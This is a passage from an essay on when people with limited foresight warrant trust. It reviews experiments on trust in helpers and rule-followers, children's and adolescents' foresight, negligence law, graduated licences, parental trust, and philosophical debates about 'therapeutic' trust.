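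Among the participants who understood the game best, 75% checked the harm when nobody could see them do it, but only 64% did when observers could. They apparently expected observers to think less of them for checking, but observers, if anything, thought slightly better of those who checked.

People can also misjudge who is trustworthy, even when their judgments follow a clear pattern. Observers trusted helpers considerably more than punishers, but in the experiments where people could check their own costs, helpers and punishers returned similar shares.

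### People who stick to a rule

A person can also follow a rule instead of acting on consequences. Everett and colleagues compared trust in two kinds of people, using a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. One person made the consequentialist judgment that it was better to save five lives than one. The other made the deontological judgment that killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences.

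In a version with real money and 144 participants, people sent 59% of their stake to a partner who had refused to push the stranger and 40% to one who had approved of pushing. They also expected the first partner to return more. Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves showed no preference, so the result wasn't simply a preference for people who agreed with them.

The trust people place in each other every day may explain this result. In the Edge conversation *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that a consequentialist seems less trustworthy because he might, in some circumstances, decide to break the rule in his dealings with you. On this explanation, the aunt minds that a large enough benefit to someone else could persuade her nephew to lend out her house, not that he predicts consequences.

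But people don't always prefer the rule-follower. The preference disappeared when the trolley could be diverted with a switch onto a track with one worker. In a comparison with 740 participants, 70% wanted to play with the rule-follower after reading about the footbridge, whereas 64% wanted to play with the consequentialist after reading about the switch. Everett and colleagues think the preferences differ because pushing the stranger uses him merely as a means of saving the others, while the worker's death is a side effect of diverting the trolley.

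A story about a wounded soldier produced a clearer exception. Enemy troops are about to capture him and torture him to death, and he begs his commander not to leave him behind. Participants sent 64% of their stake to someone who thought the commander should kill him to spare him the suffering, and 51% to someone who said that killing is always wrong. They still rated the second person as more moral. The result is somewhat ambiguous, since the first person might have been respecting the soldier's wishes or just trying to reduce suffering. Either way, participants gave more money to the person who had considered what would happen to the soldier.

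Pizarro gave a similar explanation of the findings in a Newswise press release. He said that people like those who stick to moral rules because the rules tend to stress respect for what others want, not because people admire sticklers. This fits Baier's view that a trustee's good will toward the truster matters more than how the trustee makes decisions.

The basic finding has held up better than the finding about checking costs. The entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets (2017). *The Adaptive Utility of Deontology* (2017) extended the work by presenting people's moral decisions differently. However, according to *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, earlier studies used a narrow set of dilemmas. That paper tests five features that might change the result,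 including whether the harm is deadly and whether it comes from acting or failing to act.

The rule-followers in these experiments foresee the consequences of their choices but refuse to let them decide the matter. The person who refuses to push the stranger knows that five people will die and says so. Baier's child at the sealed mailbox also follows a rule, but may have no idea what would happen to a letter on a ledge. We therefore can't learn from these experiments whether people trust agents with limited foresight.

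### Self-control and guilt

Other studies suggest that people want a trustee to keep the future in mind. *If You Are Able to Control Yourself, I Will Trust You* (Righetti and Finkenauer, 2011) reports four experiments with strangers and with people in established relationships. Participants could detect how much self-control another person generally had and when it was temporarily low. They judged people with more self-control to be more trustworthy.

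*Perceptions of Low Self-Control Undermine Interpersonal Cooperation*, a preprint, finds that people cooperate less with someone who seems to lack self-control, apparently because they trust that person less. The experimental evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Assigning participants to read about someone with high or low self-control did not have a reliably strong direct effect on cooperation. Participants who rated the person's self-control lower did tend to cooperate less, but they may have given lower ratings because they already distrusted the person.

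A person can have foresight and still lack self-control, like the nephew who remembers his promise but stays in bed. But a boy who has no idea what he'll regret has less reason to restrain himself, so a lack of foresight can leave him no reason to use the self-control he has.

Guilt-proneness involves foresight more directly. Levine and colleagues (2018) found that guilt-prone people, who anticipate feeling bad about doing wrong, are more trustworthy. To feel bad in advance about letting his aunt down, the nephew has to see that his action would let her down, but he doesn't have to work out whether he would lose money or the use of the car.

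### Declining to look and being unable to see

People trust those who control themselves for the sake of the future, and they also trust those who help others without stopping to consider what they might lose. These findings seem to conflict, but they can largely be reconciled if trusters want someone who will still do as agreed when it becomes inconvenient. Self-control and a habit of helping without weighing the losses are both reasons to expect that. No single experiment has tested this explanation against the alternatives, but it fits the results better than the idea that people prefer trustees who don't think ahead.

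Declining to weigh one's own costs is different from failing to foresee harm to others. A nephew who agrees to feed his aunt's cat without first checking what his friends are doing that weekend shows some loyalty to her. If he then props the back door open without realising that the cat will get out, his lack of foresight shows nothing about his loyalty, and it puts the cat at risk.

Studies of hesitation provide a little more evidence for the distinction. In Jordan and colleagues' work, people took it as a bad sign when someone spent time considering the costs to themselves. Everett and colleagues told 292 participants that someone had found the footbridge decision either easy or difficult. Participants judged a person who approved of pushing the stranger as less immoral if that person had found the decision difficult. So people may dislike hesitation over a personal sacrifice but approve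 of hesitation over harming somebody. However, the difficulty of the decision didn't significantly affect how much money participants sent, so this evidence rests mainly on what they said.

Choosing not to check the consequences is also different from being unable to foresee them. In Engeler and Raihani's experiments, every participant could check the price of helping. Those who helped without checking had to pay whatever it turned out to be, up to 10p, and couldn't back out once they saw it. A four-year-old who promises to lend a friend all his toys hasn't realised that lending them has a downside, and he can still take back his favourite truck when the friend picks it up. His promise is therefore much weaker evidence of loyalty than an adult's decision not to check.

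Preventing people from calculating doesn't seem to make them more cooperative. An earlier study suggested that people share more when they must decide quickly. The *Registered Replication Report* on that study found a difference only when it excluded participants who missed the time limit. Excluding them can bias the comparison, because people who answer in time may differ from those who don't. Overall, the results are consistent with time pressure having no effect. If so, helping without calculating may show that a person is already cooperative, but we shouldn't expect an agent to be cooperative just because it can't calculate.

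The games also leave out most of the competence that trust requires. The trustee only chooses what share of the money to send back, and the experimenter delivers it, so the trustee has little chance to harm the truster by mistake. The experiments therefore suggest that a trustee can respond fittingly to the truster without paying much attention to her own gains and losses. They don't show that someone who can't anticipate harm to others is fit to be trusted with anything he could damage. Testing that would require trustees who are equally willing to help but differ in how well they can predict the results of their actions, and a task in which a well-meant mistake costs the truster money.

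## What children and adolescents foresee, and how trust in them is extended

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarked that young people become good mathematicians, but that nobody expects to find a prudent young person. By prudence he meant practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what to do. A child can fully grasp mathematics because it deals in abstractions. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular things as well as general truths, and people take time to learn particulars because they learn them through experience.

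Aristotle also distinguished two ways in which deliberation can go wrong. Someone may not know that heavy water is bad, or may know this but fail to notice that the water in front of him is heavy. He thought that people with experience were often more practical than people with general knowledge. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do more for a patient's health than someone who knows that white meat is healthy but not which meats are white. Similarly, a nephew may know that leaks ruin ceilings without recognising the brown stain above the wardrobe as a sign of a leak.

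Aristotle was reporting a common opinion and offered no evidence for it beyond his explanation, but we can test that explanation. If inexperience is the main obstacle, young people who reason well should foresee consequences fairly well in familiar matters and badly in unfamiliar ones.

### When young children start to prepare for the future

The psychologist Endel Tulving told a story about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. In experiments based on this story, a child meets a problem in one place and later, somewhere else, chooses an object that could solve it.

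Redshaw and Suddendorf (2013), in *Foresight beyond the very next event*, gave 24 four-year-olds two such problems. In one, the child had a square key but the box had a triangular keyhole. In the other, a toy elephant wanted a banana and there were none. For one of the problems, each child chose immediately from six objects on the other side of the room. For the other, the child played in a second room for 15 minutes and then saw a bucket and a five-minute sand-timer. The experimenter explained that the bucket would go back to the first room when the sand ran out, and the child put one of six objects in it.

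The right object was chosen by 92% of the children with no delay and 50% with the delay, compared with 17% expected from guessing. If some children foresaw the need and the rest guessed, the proportion *p* who foresaw it satisfies p + (1 − p)/6 = 1/2, so p is 0.4. A quarter of the children explained their choice by saying what the object would be useful for later, and all of them had chosen correctly.

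In an earlier experiment that Redshaw and Suddendorf describe, three-year-olds chose well straight away, but after 15 minutes only the four-year-olds did significantly better than chance. This may be partly a failure of memory, since a child who has forgotten the locked box can't prepare to open it. Three-year-olds did much better on a task that relied on general knowledge. According to *How do episodic and semantic memory contribute to episodic foresight*, researchers asked children to pretend they were going to places such as a waterfall or a desert and to pick one of three things to take. Three-year-olds chose sensibly 74% of the time, four-year-olds 91% and five-year-olds 97%.

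In all these experiments, an adult prompts the child to choose something. In *Children's mental time travel into the future* (Ayson and Atance, 2024), ten mothers spent a week recording what their children said or did about the future without prompting. The 12 children were three, four, six or seven years old. The mothers reported 204 remarks and only 11 actions, such as a boy collecting toys for himself and his sister to play with in the car. Ayson and Atance conclude that children mostly talk about the future to get information or help from a parent, probably because they have too little control over their lives to act on their thoughts alone. The study was small, one child accounted for 70 of the 215 reports, and mothers may notice remarks more easily than actions.

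If the pattern is right, a young child's foresight is most useful with an adult nearby and much less useful when the child is alone. A four-year-old who asks whether it will be too cold to swim has foreseen a possible problem, and the adult can then check the water and decide what to do.

### Whether adolescents foresee less than adults

Beyth-Marom, Austin and colleagues (1993), in *Perceived Consequences of Risky Behaviors*, asked adolescents and adults to list what might happen if someone did or declined to do something risky, such as drinking and driving or skipping school to go to a mall. The two groups gave quite similar answers.

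Halpern-Felsher and Cauffman (2001), in *Costs and benefits of a decision*, found a clearer difference. They interviewed 223 pupils, from sixth grade (age 11 or 12) to twelfth grade (17 or 18), and young adults with an average age of 23. Participants were asked to help peers with three hypothetical dilemmas. Adults were more likely than adolescents to consider the risks and benefits and to suggest asking someone for advice. But at every age, fewer people mentioned risks and benefits than the researchers had expected.

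The two studies may have reached different results because they gave participants different tasks. Asking people to list consequences prompts them to think of some, whereas asking for advice leaves them to bring up consequences themselves. The studies also used different dilemmas and different participants, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, the second study is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the nephew, because nobody will ask him to list the consequences of letting his friends in when they arrive with a crate of beer.

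Knowing what could happen is also different from knowing how likely it is. Fischhoff's *Assessing Adolescent Decision-Making Competence* reports what American 15- and 16-year-olds predicted about their own lives in a 1997 national survey and what they later said had happened.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Being in a regular school a year later | 92.5% | 79.6% |
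| Working more than 20 hours a week, if still in school | 57.7% | 27.2% |
| Becoming pregnant within a year (girls) | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| Being arrested within a year | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Dying within a year | 18.7% | 0.1% |

For events other than death, the teenagers who gave an event a higher chance were more likely to experience it. They therefore knew something about their own futures, even where the average forecast was far off. Their forecasts of death were much too high and sometimes inconsistent. Some of those who answered "50" probably meant that they had no idea, but the median answer was still 10%. Among those who gave different chances of dying within a year and dying by age 20, a third gave the lower chance to dying by age 20, even though that period was longer.

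These answers hardly suggest that teenagers think they are invulnerable. *Risk-Perception* compared teenagers with adults and found that the teenagers were less optimistic than their parents about avoiding injury and illness. But they played down the danger of doing something harmful once or occasionally, and most people would presumably describe going to one party that way.

According to Fischhoff, by the middle of adolescence most people have roughly the same imperfect cognitive skills as adults, but may lack the knowledge that a particular choice requires. This is close to Aristotle's view. The survey gives that view limited support, because it included no adults for comparison and asked teenagers what would happen to them, not what their actions would cause. A boy can correctly predict that he will finish school but not know that a pan of oil left on a hot stove can catch fire.

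### Foreseeing a consequence and giving it too little weight

Aristotle, in *Book 1*, held that being young in years matters less than living by one's feelings, and that knowing how best to live doesn't help people who lack self-control. A nephew who lacks it may know exactly how a party will damage the carpet and still throw one. Asking people to list consequences can't reveal this failing, so psychologists also study how people trade present rewards against future ones.

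In 2009, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues published a study of 935 people aged 10 to 30, who chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Those aged 10 to 13 discounted the later rewards significantly more than those aged 16 and over, and the 14- and 15-year-olds fell in between. By their own account, participants under 16 also cared less about the future than older ones did, and thought less about what their choices might lead to. The tendency to make plans kept developing into young adulthood.

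Later results are mixed. *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence* describes a study that followed people between the ages of 9 and 23 for ten years, in which discounting declined and then levelled off in late adolescence. Two other studies found no change, one between the ages of 15 and 20 and the other over six years in people who were 13 to 15 at the start. The first is compatible with Steinberg's result, since most of the change may happen before 16. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because discounting should still have been changing in its youngest participants.

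It is also hard to tell from such choices whether someone undervalues the future or predicts it badly. Fischhoff lists several reasons for preferring money now, including doubt about being alive to collect it later. Suppose a teenager believes the median forecast of a 10% chance of dying within a year. Even if he cares about next year as much as this one, he should demand about $111 next year to give up $100 today (100/0.9). He will look impatient because he overestimates his chance of dying.

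How well adolescents reason also depends heavily on conditions. According to the review *Risk and Rationality in Adolescent Decision Making*, they can in principle make rational decisions in pursuit of their goals, but they are likely to reason worse than adults in the heat of passion, with their peers around, on the spur of the moment or in unfamiliar situations. Inexperience explains the difficulty with unfamiliar situations, as Aristotle would expect, but it doesn't obviously explain the effect of peers.

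This evidence bears on premise 4 of the argument against trusting agents with limited foresight, that some agents cannot anticipate the relevant effects of their actions. The premise seems true of many three-year-olds when a few minutes pass between seeing a problem and getting the chance to prepare for it. It is much less plausible for a 16-year-old considering a party, because he can probably foresee the ordinary effects when asked. His aunt should worry about whether he will think of them, and care enough, when his friends are at the door. A rule against visitors would then help more than explaining the damage a party can do.

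Age is only a rough guide to how maturely someone makes decisions. Cauffman et al. found that socially responsible decisions were significantly more common among young adults than among adolescents, with no appreciable increase after 19. But adolescents of the same age differed considerably, and people who scored higher on responsibility, perspective and temperance made more mature decisions whatever their age. An aunt who has known her nephew for 16 years can use what she knows about him, but legislators make rules for people they have never met, so they rely much more on age.

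### Negligence by children and by those who entrust things to them

Negligence law deals with people who cause harm by taking too little care. An adult must take the care a reasonable person would take, even if he is scatterbrained. Courts usually compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, adopts this rule and also treats children under five as incapable of negligence.

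The English case *Mullin v Richards* (1998) shows how negligence law adjusts for a child's foresight. Two 15-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers in a classroom when one ruler snapped and a piece went into one girl's eye. The Court of Appeal considered what an ordinarily prudent and reasonable 15-year-old would have foreseen, rather than what an adult would have. It found too little evidence that such a girl would have foreseen an injury, so it held that the other girl was not liable.

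American courts make an exception for dangerous activities that are normally for adults, such as driving. In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), a 13-year-old was driving a snowmobile when an 11-year-old passenger badly injured her thumb. The Supreme Court of Washington held the driver to the adult standard. The judges did this to protect other people and discourage immature drivers, not because they supposed that a 13-year-old driver foresees as much as an adult one.

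These standards determine who is at fault, not who is fit to be trusted. The court had no grounds to blame the girl with the ruler, but a teacher who had seen the accident would have been unwise to let her go on fencing. In the snowmobile case, the court did not accept the child's limited foresight as an excuse, but it was still a strong reason not to give him the snowmobile.

Someone who hands such things over can be liable for the resulting harm under the law of negligent entrustment. The American rule applies when the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use the object dangerously because of youth or inexperience. An early English example is *Dixon v Bell* (1816). The defendant had left a loaded gun at his lodgings and sent a servant girl, aged about 13, to fetch it. He asked the landlord to remove the priming, the powder that sets off the charge, and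 the landlord did so. The girl then pointed the gun at a small boy in play and pulled the trigger. It fired and wounded him, and the court held the defendant liable for not making the gun safe.

The defendant had foreseen the danger and taken a precaution, but he assumed that the gun was harmless without its priming. The girl presumably assumed the same, with much less reason to know better. An entruster therefore has to foresee dangers that the trustee will not. Since the entruster's liability depends on what he knew or had reason to know, the rule mainly concerns whether his trust was justified. Someone who lends a car to a nephew who can't drive may escape liability if the nephew had a forged licence and a convincing manner.

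### Licences that come in stages

Graduated driving licences match the task to the trustee. A beginner first drives with a supervising adult, then alone but typically with limits on night driving and young passengers, and finally without those restrictions. The passenger limits fit the evidence that adolescents make worse decisions around their peers. The supervised stage gives the learner experience with particular roads and mistakes, the kind of experience Aristotle thought young people lacked.

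The schemes reduce crashes among the youngest drivers. In 2011, Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling reviewed 34 studies for Cochrane, a network that evaluates health evidence. Across the five studies with the relevant adjusted figures, crashes per head of population among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year.

The effect on older teenagers is less encouraging. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared American states over time and found that the rate of fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers was 26% lower under strong graduated schemes than with none. Among 18-year-olds it was 12% higher. For 16- to 19-year-olds together, there was no significant difference. The increase among 18-year-olds may be because some teenagers waited until that age, when many states' restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with little practice. Another possible explanation is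 that those who went through the scheme had less experience of driving at night or with friends.

Crashes per head of population fall if 16-year-olds simply drive less, so the fall at 16 doesn't show that drivers foresaw more. Fewer crashes may be reason enough to have the scheme, even if it doesn't make young drivers more trustworthy. Limits that keep trustees out of difficult situations also keep them from learning about those situations, so the timing of each new freedom matters.

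### What a parent's trust rests on

Parents can't supervise an adolescent as closely as an instructor supervises a learner driver, because adolescents spend more and more time away from home. *To know you is to trust you* (Stattin, Kerr and Trost, 1999) compared how well parents' trust in their child might be explained by their knowledge of the child's feelings and concerns, past delinquency and daily activities. Knowledge of daily activities predicted trust better than knowledge of past delinquency did, and knowledge the child had volunteered was most closely linked to trust.

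A child's volunteered account of the day may count for more than a record of delinquency because trust is not only a prediction from past behaviour. A boy who tells his mother where he has been without being asked lets her correct his plans before they go wrong, and shows that he is willing to be corrected. In Jones's terms, he may also be responding to the fact that she is counting on him to keep her informed. A daughter who says "we're going to swim in the quarry" lets her father foresee the danger of cold water, even if she has not.

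The finding identifies what is associated with parents' trust, but doesn't establish whether they trust the right children. The direction of influence is also unclear, because adolescents may tell more to parents who already trust them. *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships* (2024) reports that adolescents disclose less and keep more secrets when they get on badly with their parents. What a parent hears therefore depends on the relationship as well as on what the child has been doing.

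Keijsers, Frijns and colleagues (2009), in *Developmental links of adolescent disclosure*, followed families over time and found that, in mothers' and adolescents' reports, a steeper rise in delinquency went with a steeper fall in disclosure. Levels of disclosure and delinquency were also more strongly linked in families where parents were more supportive. This suggests that an adolescent's silence is some evidence of delinquency, particularly when he has a good relationship with his parents. The findings don't show whether adolescents go quiet because they have something to hide or get into trouble because nobody knows what they are doing.

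Disclosure can also mislead. *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy* gives the example of an adolescent who tells her parents about a party, the music and her crush on a classmate, but not that she drank alcohol. Her parents may trust her more afterwards, with some justification, although she left out what they most needed to know. Some widely used questionnaires on disclosure also include questions about concealment, so it is hard to tell whether the results are due to telling more or hiding less.

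An adolescent can only disclose what he thinks worth mentioning. If he doesn't realise it matters that a friend's older brother had been drinking before offering everyone a lift, he may leave it out of an otherwise honest account. Volunteered information therefore makes up for poor foresight when the child happens to mention the relevant fact, but less well when he must recognise the danger to think of mentioning it.

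### Whether trust in a supervised child is trust in the supervisor

Suppose the aunt leaves her goldfish with a five-year-old whose mother has agreed to supervise. One might say that the aunt is really trusting the mother. If this is true of supervised children generally, they are not examples of trust in agents with limited foresight. Negligent entrustment and the first stage of a graduated licence partly support this view, since both make an adult responsible for what a young person may fail to foresee.

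How far the claim holds depends on how many mistakes the supervisor would catch. If the child makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of occasions and the supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of them, things go wrong on e(1 − c) of occasions. If one child forgets to feed the fish on 10% of days and another forgets on 40%, a mother who catches every lapse makes them equally safe. If she catches 95%, the fish goes hungry on 0.5% of days with the first child and 2% with the second, which the aunt may not mind. If she catches half, the figures are 5% and 20%, and the aunt has good reason to care which child it is.

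A late meal is easy to put right, but some mistakes happen too fast for a supervisor to correct. A mother in the passenger seat of an ordinary car has no brake pedal, and if her son pulls out in front of a lorry, her warning may come too late. She can decide beforehand whether to take him onto that road, but once there she has to rely on him to brake.

The supervisor also has to decide when to stop watching. When the mother goes upstairs and leaves her daughter with the fish food, she relies on the child not to tip in the whole tub. Even if the aunt trusts only the mother, the mother still relies on the child. Parents rely on adolescents even more. If most of what parents know comes from what their children tell them, supervision away from home depends on the child's honesty, so a parent can supervise well only if the child is already somewhat trustworthy.

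Cabezas, in *Are Children Moral Agents?*, argues that young children are moral agents, and that recognising this doesn't reduce adults' duty to protect them. This gives a philosophical case for treating children as trustees in their own right. She cites evidence that three-year-olds judge someone who breaks a rule on purpose to be naughtier than someone who breaks it by accident, and that children of about five can predict behaviour from past emotional experiences. Judging what someone has done is easier than foreseeing the effects of one's own action, so a child could be a moral agent in this sense and still be very bad at looking after a pet. But if Cabezas is right, a child can be answerable for some things while an adult is answerable for the rest. Courts already accept such a division, since a child old enough to be negligent can be liable alongside the adult who supplied the dangerous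 object.

The aunt may therefore trust the five-year-old to feed the fish and to say so if she forgets, and trust the mother to notice if the water turns green.

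## Trusting someone in order to make them trustworthy

An aunt who leaves her goldfish with a five-year-old may care less about the fish than about what the child will learn from looking after it. In *The Ethics of Trust*, H. J. N. Horsburgh (1960) called trust "therapeutic" when the truster extends it partly to make the other person more trustworthy. If such trust can be warranted, it seems doubtful that only trustworthy agents warrant trust, which is premise 1 of the argument against trusting agents with limited foresight.

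*The Practical Rationality of Trust* quotes a well-known example from Richard Holton (1994), in which a shopkeeper discovers that her new employee has just been convicted of petty theft and wonders whether to trust him with the till. Holton thinks she can simply decide to trust him. If so, trust doesn't require believing that he is honest, because she can't simply decide to believe that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, more cautiously, that people may be unable to make themselves trust someone without any evidence of trustworthiness.

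### How trust might change the trustee

The simplest explanation, which Philip Pettit proposed in 1995, is that people want others to think well of them. When the shopkeeper leaves her employee alone with the till, he sees that she is relying on him and concludes that she thinks he is honest. He likes having her good opinion and knows he could lose it by stealing, so he has an extra reason to leave the money alone. The shopkeeper can anticipate this, so she may have good reason to trust him even if she knows nothing in his favour.

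*The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) traces related ideas to David Hume, who thought that people want to be admired and also to have the qualities that others admire. It also mentions Oliver Twist's distress at the thought that Mr Brownlow, who has trusted him, will think Oliver stole his books.

The desire to be thought well of has limits as a motive. An employee who cares only about the shopkeeper's opinion of him has no reason not to take a coin she will never miss. The shopkeeper may also have to hide her reasons for trusting him, since he would hardly feel admired if he knew she was counting on his vanity.

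In *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008), Victoria McGeer based this kind of trust on hope instead. A hopeful shopkeeper knows the employee may steal, but she focuses on what he could become and treats him accordingly. Seeing himself as she sees him may encourage him to become that person. She has nothing to hide, because she can tell him she isn't certain of him but hopes he will do well.

McGeer and Pettit (2017) developed these ideas into their empowering theory of trust. On this theory, the truster makes it plain that she is relying on the trustee, and he recognises this. Her reliance gives him a reason to do what she is relying on him to do, and her expectation makes him more sensitive to that reason than he would be on his own. With practice, this sensitivity may become part of his character, so that he responds even to people who encourage him less.

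None of these mechanisms requires the trustee to foresee distant consequences. He has to notice that someone is relying on him and has hopes for him, which is close to the awareness that Jones requires of a trustworthy person. Young children may therefore be able to respond to therapeutic trust even if they foresee few of the effects of their actions.

### Experiments on self-fulfilling trust

Some evidence suggests that trusting people can make them more trustworthy. A 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, described by the University of Toronto's education institute, OISE (2024), involved 328 kindergarteners in a series of field experiments. An adult asked some of the children to help with a small task, such as holding her house keys, and told them she would trust them in future. The children then took a counting test on which they could cheat. Those she had trusted were significantly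 less likely to cheat than the others.

The children behaved better on a task that had nothing to do with the keys, so they weren't just taking care of what the adult had given them. But the same adult ran the test, so they may have wanted to keep her good opinion in particular. The result doesn't show that they would have been more honest with someone else, or a month later.

A German mentoring programme provides some evidence of a longer-term effect. According to a release on the science news service idw, volunteers spent one afternoon a week with children for about a year, cooking, playing football or doing crafts in a warm and trusting environment. The programme offered 212 children a mentor. In the mentored group, 44% cheated, compared with 58% of a control group. But the mentors gave the children much more than trust, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to trust.

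Bacharach and colleagues measured the effect of trust more precisely in a laboratory game with 80 adults. A truster chose whether to trust her partner. If she trusted him and he kept her trust, each gained £3. If he broke it, he gained £4.50 and she lost £3. The game had three versions, which differed only in what happened if she withheld trust.

Before choosing, each truster stated how likely she thought her partner was to keep her trust. Each trustee saw the average of the other trusters' statements and guessed what his own partner had said. Because he never saw his partner's statement, she couldn't influence him by exaggerating. The two then chose at the same time. The last two columns below show how often trustees would keep trust, according to the paper's final statistical model.

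| Version | Payoffs if she withholds trust (truster, trustee) | Trustees who kept trust | Estimate if he thinks she has no confidence in him | Estimate if he thinks she has full confidence in him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | £0, £3 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Kind | £0, £0 | 40% | 21% | 70% |
| Needy | −£1.50, £0 | 52% | 21% | 91% |

In the kind version, trusting someone gives him a chance to earn money he wouldn't otherwise get. In the needy version, the truster also loses money if she withholds trust. Perceived confidence made a large difference in these two versions but apparently none in the gratuitous version, where the trustee would have had his £3 anyway. People may respond to another person's confidence only when they feel some sympathy or respect for her, or see her trust as doing them a favour.

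The experimenters didn't assign the trustees' guesses at random, so the guesses may not have caused the behaviour. Someone who already intends to keep trust may assume that his partner expects it. Bacharach and colleagues reply that guesses would then be related to behaviour in the same way in all three versions, which they weren't. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because the difference between the kind and needy versions only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and in a larger preliminary model, perceived confidence had a significant effect in the gratuitous version too.

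Sapienza and Zingales (2009) found the same pattern with mistrust in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*. People behaved untrustworthily when they saw that others expected little of them.

### When the trustee sees through it

That finding is a problem for therapeutic trust, because the truster usually has doubts. If the nephew discovers that his aunt gave him the keys to improve his character, and that she half expects him to throw a party, the harm from her low expectations may outweigh the benefit of being given the keys.

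Estimates from the kind version of Bacharach and colleagues' experiment suggest that trusting pays only if the trustee overestimates the truster's confidence. If trusters knew how often trustees keep trust, and trustees knew how confident trusters are, both figures would be about 39%. A truster would then lose 66p on average by trusting (0.39 × £3 − 0.61 × £3). She breaks even only if her partner thinks she is about 61% confident, which is too high because only half of trustees keep trust at that level.

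In the needy version, the figures agree at about 85%. Trusting then earns her £2.10 on average, whereas not trusting loses her £1.50, and nobody has to be mistaken. So an aunt who really has nobody else to feed the cat may get a good response by telling her nephew so. However, Bacharach and colleagues warn that "need" is only a convenient label for a difference in payoffs, which the players may have interpreted in other ways.

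McGeer's account offers another reply to the objection, since the aunt openly admits that she is hoping and the nephew has no pretense to discover. But admitting this also tells him that she has doubts. In the kindergarten experiments, the adult told the children that she would trust them. We don't know whether they would have cheated less if she had said, "I'm not sure I can trust you, but I hope so."

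### Whether trust can be justified when it does not fit

Hardin would say therapeutic trust is a mistake even if it works. He holds that trusting someone is just believing that they are trustworthy, so only evidence of their trustworthiness can justify trusting them. Trusting someone for the sake of good results would then be like believing in God because it is a good bet, as Pascal's wager recommends.

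In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones agrees with Hardin that trust fits trustworthy people, as fear fits dangerous things. But Hardin conflates whether trust is fitting or well-grounded with whether a person is justified, all things considered, in trusting. Jones separates these questions, which leaves room for trust that doesn't fit but is justified because it might make an untrustworthy person trustworthy. Jones doesn't claim in the paper that such trust is ever justified, only that the relation between trust and trustworthiness doesn't rule it out.

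A defender of premise 1 could amend it so that the nephew has to be trustworthy only by the time it matters, not when his aunt hands him the keys. If her trust makes him turn his friends away on Saturday, it will be well-grounded by then. The amendment seems sensible if his motives are the problem, since her trust may affect them immediately. It helps much less if he can't anticipate what a leak will do, because he is unlikely to learn that between Friday and Saturday.

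### Whether therapeutic trust is full trust

Pamela Hieronymi defends premise 1 differently. She holds that trust is full only when the truster believes that the other person will do what she trusts them to do. Carter discusses her example of someone who tells one secret to a person she fully believes in and another to a person she doubts but wants to build trust with. Both people give away what she told them, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons. Hieronymi thinks the first person's betrayal is deeper because there was more trust to betray.

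Carter replies that a truster's confidence might be completely irrational, and that irrational confidence would make her feel more betrayed without making the betrayal any worse. Hieronymi also points out that a teenager could fairly complain, "But you don't really trust me". Carter answers that the teenager could just as well be grateful to someone who trusted him despite her doubts. That gratitude is natural, but it isn't strong evidence of full trust, because he might just be grateful that she took a risk for his sake.

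Karen Frost-Arnold's approach counts both kinds of trust as full trust. On her view, trusters only have to take it for granted in their planning that the trustee will come through, whether or not they believe it. Carter's counterexample is a parent who lends a teenager the car for the weekend and buys extra insurance. The parent isn't planning on the car's safe return but still seems to trust the teenager with it. Arnon Keren argues that trusting involves declining to take precautions. Carter thinks this may hold for trusting someone's word, but distinguishes insurance, which only limits the damage, from precautions that make failure less likely, such as hiring people to accompany the driver.

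If Hieronymi is right, premise 1 may be true of full trust, but the aunt can still have good reason to give her nephew the keys while she doubts him. Whether philosophers would call her attitude trust makes little practical difference to her, since it is up to her nephew whether he looks after the house properly.

### How to do it well

Carter distinguishes two kinds of therapeutic trust. Ordinary trust tends to strengthen relationships, even if the truster only wants someone to take care of her house. Carter calls this default therapeutic trust and doesn't find it very interesting. In overriding therapeutic trust, the truster wouldn't take the risk just to get her house looked after, but takes it because she wants to build trust.

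The second kind succeeds only if the trustee takes care of things as entrusted and trust grows as a result. The aunt fails if her nephew throws a party, or if he looks after the house perfectly but their relationship is no stronger. She also fails if he comes to trust her more that weekend for an unrelated reason, such as reading false stories about sacrifices she once made for him.

Some people won't respond to being trusted, however skilfully the truster chooses. Carter imagines Diane, a troubled teenager whose neighbour asks her to babysit, hoping to build a bond with her. After a recent trauma, Diane is closed to trusting anyone, so the babysitting goes well but builds no trust. In another version, she is open to trust in general but bears a grudge against this neighbour. Carter concludes that overriding therapeutic trust requires openness and reciprocity.

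In the version with the grudge, the babysitting makes Diane more trustworthy in general. The neighbour's trust still fails by Carter's standard, because it built nothing between the two of them, but it succeeds by Horsburgh's original aim of making someone more trustworthy. Horsburgh's aim seems more relevant to whether an agent with limited foresight can come to warrant trust.

The truster also has to choose a task of the right size. Carter describes a chief executive who gives a junior employee an enormous responsibility, hoping to start a romance. The employee is likely to fail, so the gesture is unlikely to build trust. At the other extreme, a teenager asked to look after a small cactus for a weekend will almost certainly succeed, but this will hardly affect the relationship. Therapeutic trust needs a task at which the trustee could realistically fail.

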